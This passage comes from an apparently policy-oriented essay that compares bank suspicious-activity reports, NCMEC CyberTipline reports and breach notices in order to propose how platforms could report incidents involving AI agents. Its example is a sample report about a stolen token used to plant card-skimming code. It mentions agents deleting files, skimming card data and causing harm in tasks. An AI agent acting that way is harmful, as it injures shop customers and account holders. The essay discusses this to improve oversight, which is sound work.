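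Banks file some reports mainly to protect themselves. Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* attributes this mainly to fear of criticism from bank examiners, and quotes a tax investigator's complaint that "if everything is important, then nothing is important." Other banks report too little. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) found that banks under more pressure to make profits adopt laxer reporting policies, which attract criminal customers. Server hosts might do the same if the law let them decide what looked suspicious. Operators of harmful agents would then move to the hosts that reported least.

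### A million reports from Amazon

Online services report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the non-profit centre NCMEC runs. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the total.

NCMEC classes a report as a "referral" if it gives the police enough information to act on, usually details of the user, the image and a possible location. Reports with too little information, or about images that have already gone viral, are "informational". In 2025 NCMEC counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports, so roughly 80% were referrals, up from 49% in 2022. The 80% is approximate because the two counts add up to more than the year's total, which means they don't cover quite the same reports as that total. Part of the increase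 since 2022 may come from letting platforms report known memes in batches.

Even a report with enough detail may not lead to action. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed 66 people, including police, platform employees, lawyers and NCMEC staff. They found two estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest, 5% and 7.6%. Both are rough, since one comes from congressional testimony and the other from a single officer.

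Grossman and colleagues still consider the system enormously valuable because it leads to rescues. They think the main problem is that officers can't tell which reports matter. Two reports may each describe one person uploading one image, but investigating only one of them would uncover a child whom the uploader is abusing. One detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, or about eight every working day.

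The surge in AI-related reports shows that a reporting system can badly mislead people. NCMEC received 67,000 such reports in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Amazon filed 380,000 of those reports, and none of Amazon's concerned AI-generated images. The company had been scanning images from the web before using them to train its models. The reporting form has a single box labelled "Generative AI", which companies tick for several different reasons. The New York Times wrote of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. Bloomberg uncovered the facts about Amazon's reports in January 2026, and Pfefferkorn then pointed them out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

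Most of the reports were also false alarms. Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports about training data in 2025 and, after human review, retracted 99.6% of them, leaving 4,376. NCMEC could not have caught the mistake from the reports, because they included neither the image nor its hash. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon's defence that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that reports from this channel would not contain enough information to act on. So for more than a year, Amazon sent reports that it knew the police could not use. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved in early 2026.

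### Breach notices and identity theft

A breach notice goes to the person whose data was stolen, who can respond without waiting for the police. Breach notification is the only one of the three duties for which researchers have measured an effect on the harm itself. US states adopted their notification laws in different years, which let researchers compare identity theft before and after each law took effect. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti made this comparison using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%.

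The estimate is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. Many victims never complain to the commission, and a notice may prompt more of them to do so, which would hide part of the benefit. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) studied the years 2005 to 2017 and also found that the laws reduced identity theft, but slowly.

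The modest effect is unsurprising, because notices often arrive late and people may ignore them. In a survey that the research organisation RAND published in 2016, 44% of people who remembered receiving a notice already knew about the breach. But 62% accepted the free credit monitoring that companies offered, so many recipients do act when a notice gives them something easy to do. Hugging Face's announcement in July 2026 gave users such a step by telling them to replace their access tokens. But an agent can use a stolen token within seconds, so a platform that cancels the tokens itself will prevent more harm than one that only sends a notice.

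### What makes a report useful

A clear reporting trigger helps, but it doesn't ensure action. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions is clear, yet according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The government set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold of about $72,880 would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports. An equally simple trigger for agents, such as any deletion of a repository, would probably also produce reports that mostly go unopened.

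Reporting triggers that require judgement cause over-reporting when the law punishes only failures to report. Grossman and colleagues describe a platform that finds an explicit image of someone who might be 17 or 22. The platform will report the image because it faces no penalty for reporting an image of an adult but may face a large fine for failing to report one of a child.

What a report contains matters as much as what triggers it. *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary of its study, lists what makes a report easier to act on: details of the offender and victim, the file or chat itself, and the time of the incident, with an explanation of what that time refers to. The most useful IP address is the one the offender used for the upload. One platform at first supplied only login addresses, which are less helpful.

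Platforms should also state what they suspect. An officer told Grossman and colleagues about a platform that listed an account's password changes without comment. The officer suspected, correctly, that somebody had hacked the account, but felt obliged to investigate its owner anyway. Some platforms avoid such comments because they fear being wrong or damaging a prosecution. Grossman and colleagues prefer the approach of another platform, which gives its assessment and tells the police to verify it.

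A report can do a lot of good if it quickly reaches someone with the power to act. FinCEN also runs a small programme for victims of online fraud, which asks foreign counterparts to freeze stolen money before the thief moves it. In 2025 it handled 392 referrals, in which victims reported losing $362.6 million. Foreign partners froze half of that, and victims got $95.5 million back. These were presumably cases where recovery looked possible, so the success rate would be lower for ordinary reports.

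Companies also need to know whether their reports were useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies mostly don't record how they use bank reports, so FinCEN can't give banks comprehensive feedback. Platforms rarely hear back about CyberTipline reports either. One platform had been submitting many files that its AI tool had wrongly flagged. NCMEC wrote to the company, but worded the message so kindly that an employee didn't understand the problem. The company investigated only after NCMEC told it more directly that it would appear on a public list of companies with unusable reports.

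In April 2026, FinCEN proposed judging banks' programmes by whether they give investigators useful information, rather than by technical compliance alone (FinCEN, 2026).

### A sample report about an agent

Suppose that somebody uses Dana's access token at 3 a.m. to change the checkout page of her shop, so that it sends customers' card numbers to an outside server. The code host notices a few hours later. A useful report might look like this:

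| Field | Sample entry | Could the code host fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Event and harm | Added code that sends card numbers to an outside server; number of shoppers affected unknown | Yes |
| Time of the actions | 2 December 2026, 03:10:22 to 03:10:49 UTC | Yes |
| Account and credential | dana-r; the token's ID and hash, but not the token itself | Yes |
| Network address during the actions | 198.51.100.7, new to this account | Yes |
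| Evidence | Log entries and the changed code, attached | Yes, if it saves them before the log expires |
| Human review | An employee read the code at 09:20 | Yes |
| Reason to suspect an agent | 31 files changed in 27 seconds | Partly, because an ordinary script could do this too |
| Likely relation to the account holder | Token probably stolen; not verified | Partly, as a labelled guess |
| Distinctive text sent to the agent | Error message containing the code 8F3K-22QX | Yes, if it keeps its replies |
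| Agent ID | None presented | Only if the agent presents one |
| Model and vendor | Unknown | Rarely |
| Operator | Unknown | Rarely, if the token was stolen |
| Instructions to the agent | Unknown | No, unless the host supplies the agent |
| Response so far | Token cancelled; shop told at 09:25 | Yes |

The host can supply nearly everything the shop needs to protect its customers, and enough for other platforms to search their own logs for the same address or code. It can't supply most of the facts needed to determine who is to blame. The form should accept "unknown", because a company that doesn't know which model was involved will guess if it has to name one.

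A single box marked "AI agent" would repeat the CyberTipline's mistake. A tick could mean that an agent carried out the attack, that an agent was the target, or merely that the host's detection software uses AI. The form should have a separate box for each. Hosts should also file one report per incident. For DseWiki, one report giving the number of edits would have been far more useful than a report on each edit.

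The shop should get the report first, since it has to fix the page and warn its customers. A national response team could use a copy to warn other shops. If the team also had an arrangement with model vendors, it could ask them to search their logs for the error code, as Chocron and colleagues propose. The vendor that found the code could then fill in the missing fields.

A wiki moderator could file a much shorter version with the times, the addresses, a few sample edits and an email address for replies. If that report had been in a searchable database, an investigator who later found the same odd phrases on another site could have connected the two, even though the report would have seemed trivial in June 2026. Bank reports are useful in a similar way, since investigators read many of them only when a suspect's name comes up in another case.

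### Where the comparison fails

Agents act much faster than bank customers, and software that detects them could file reports just as quickly. Suppose the law required a report whenever an agent appeared to be acting, and a code host that received a million commits a day used the best detector that Horikawa and colleagues tested. At the rate they measured, it would flag about 88,000 commits a day, or 32 million a year. That is more reports than the CyberTipline received from all companies combined in 2025, and most of the flagged commits would probably be people's work. A reporting trigger based on serious harm would avoid most of these reports.

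Even with a harm-based trigger, automation tends to increase the number of reports. Banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed about 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009) attributes the rise mainly to automated monitoring and well-publicised penalties. Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance software, expects banks' own AI agents to cause another surge. The authorities could use AI to sort the reports, and probably would have to. This would help detectives who receive thousands of similar reports, but it could not supply an image or network address that a company had left out.

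The difference in speed also limits what a report can achieve. Banks normally have 30 days to file after detecting something suspicious, which is tolerable when a money launderer keeps using the same account. In the Medicare case, a report filed the next day could have warned other agencies and preserved evidence, but it would have come too late to stop the agent.

The harder problem is that a report about an agent may contain no name, or the wrong one. A bank report names a customer whom the bank has already identified, and investigators search the database largely by name. The only person named in the sample report is Dana, whose token was stolen. If investigators treated her as the suspect, as the officer in the hacked-account case felt obliged to treat the account holder, the report would harm her. A database of agent incidents would have to label account holders clearly as possible victims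 and let investigators search by network address, token hash or text.

The system investigators use to query banks might transfer to model vendors better than mandatory reporting does. Investigators can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts or transactions for someone suspected of money laundering or terrorism. In 2025 they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and organisations, and got 64,259 positive replies from a network of 13,887 institutions, according to FinCEN. Investigators could similarly ask model vendors to search for a planted code or a server's ID instead of a name. The banks' experience suggests that thousands of companies can answer such requests routinely, though searching customer records for a name is much simpler than searching the text of every session.

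Finally, US law forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported, because a criminal who knew could destroy evidence or move the money. That rule would be a mistake for most agent incidents. If an honest operator's agent is deleting a stranger's files, the operator can probably stop it fastest, so the platform should contact the operator before filing a report. Secrecy makes sense only when the platform has reason to think the operator intended the harm.
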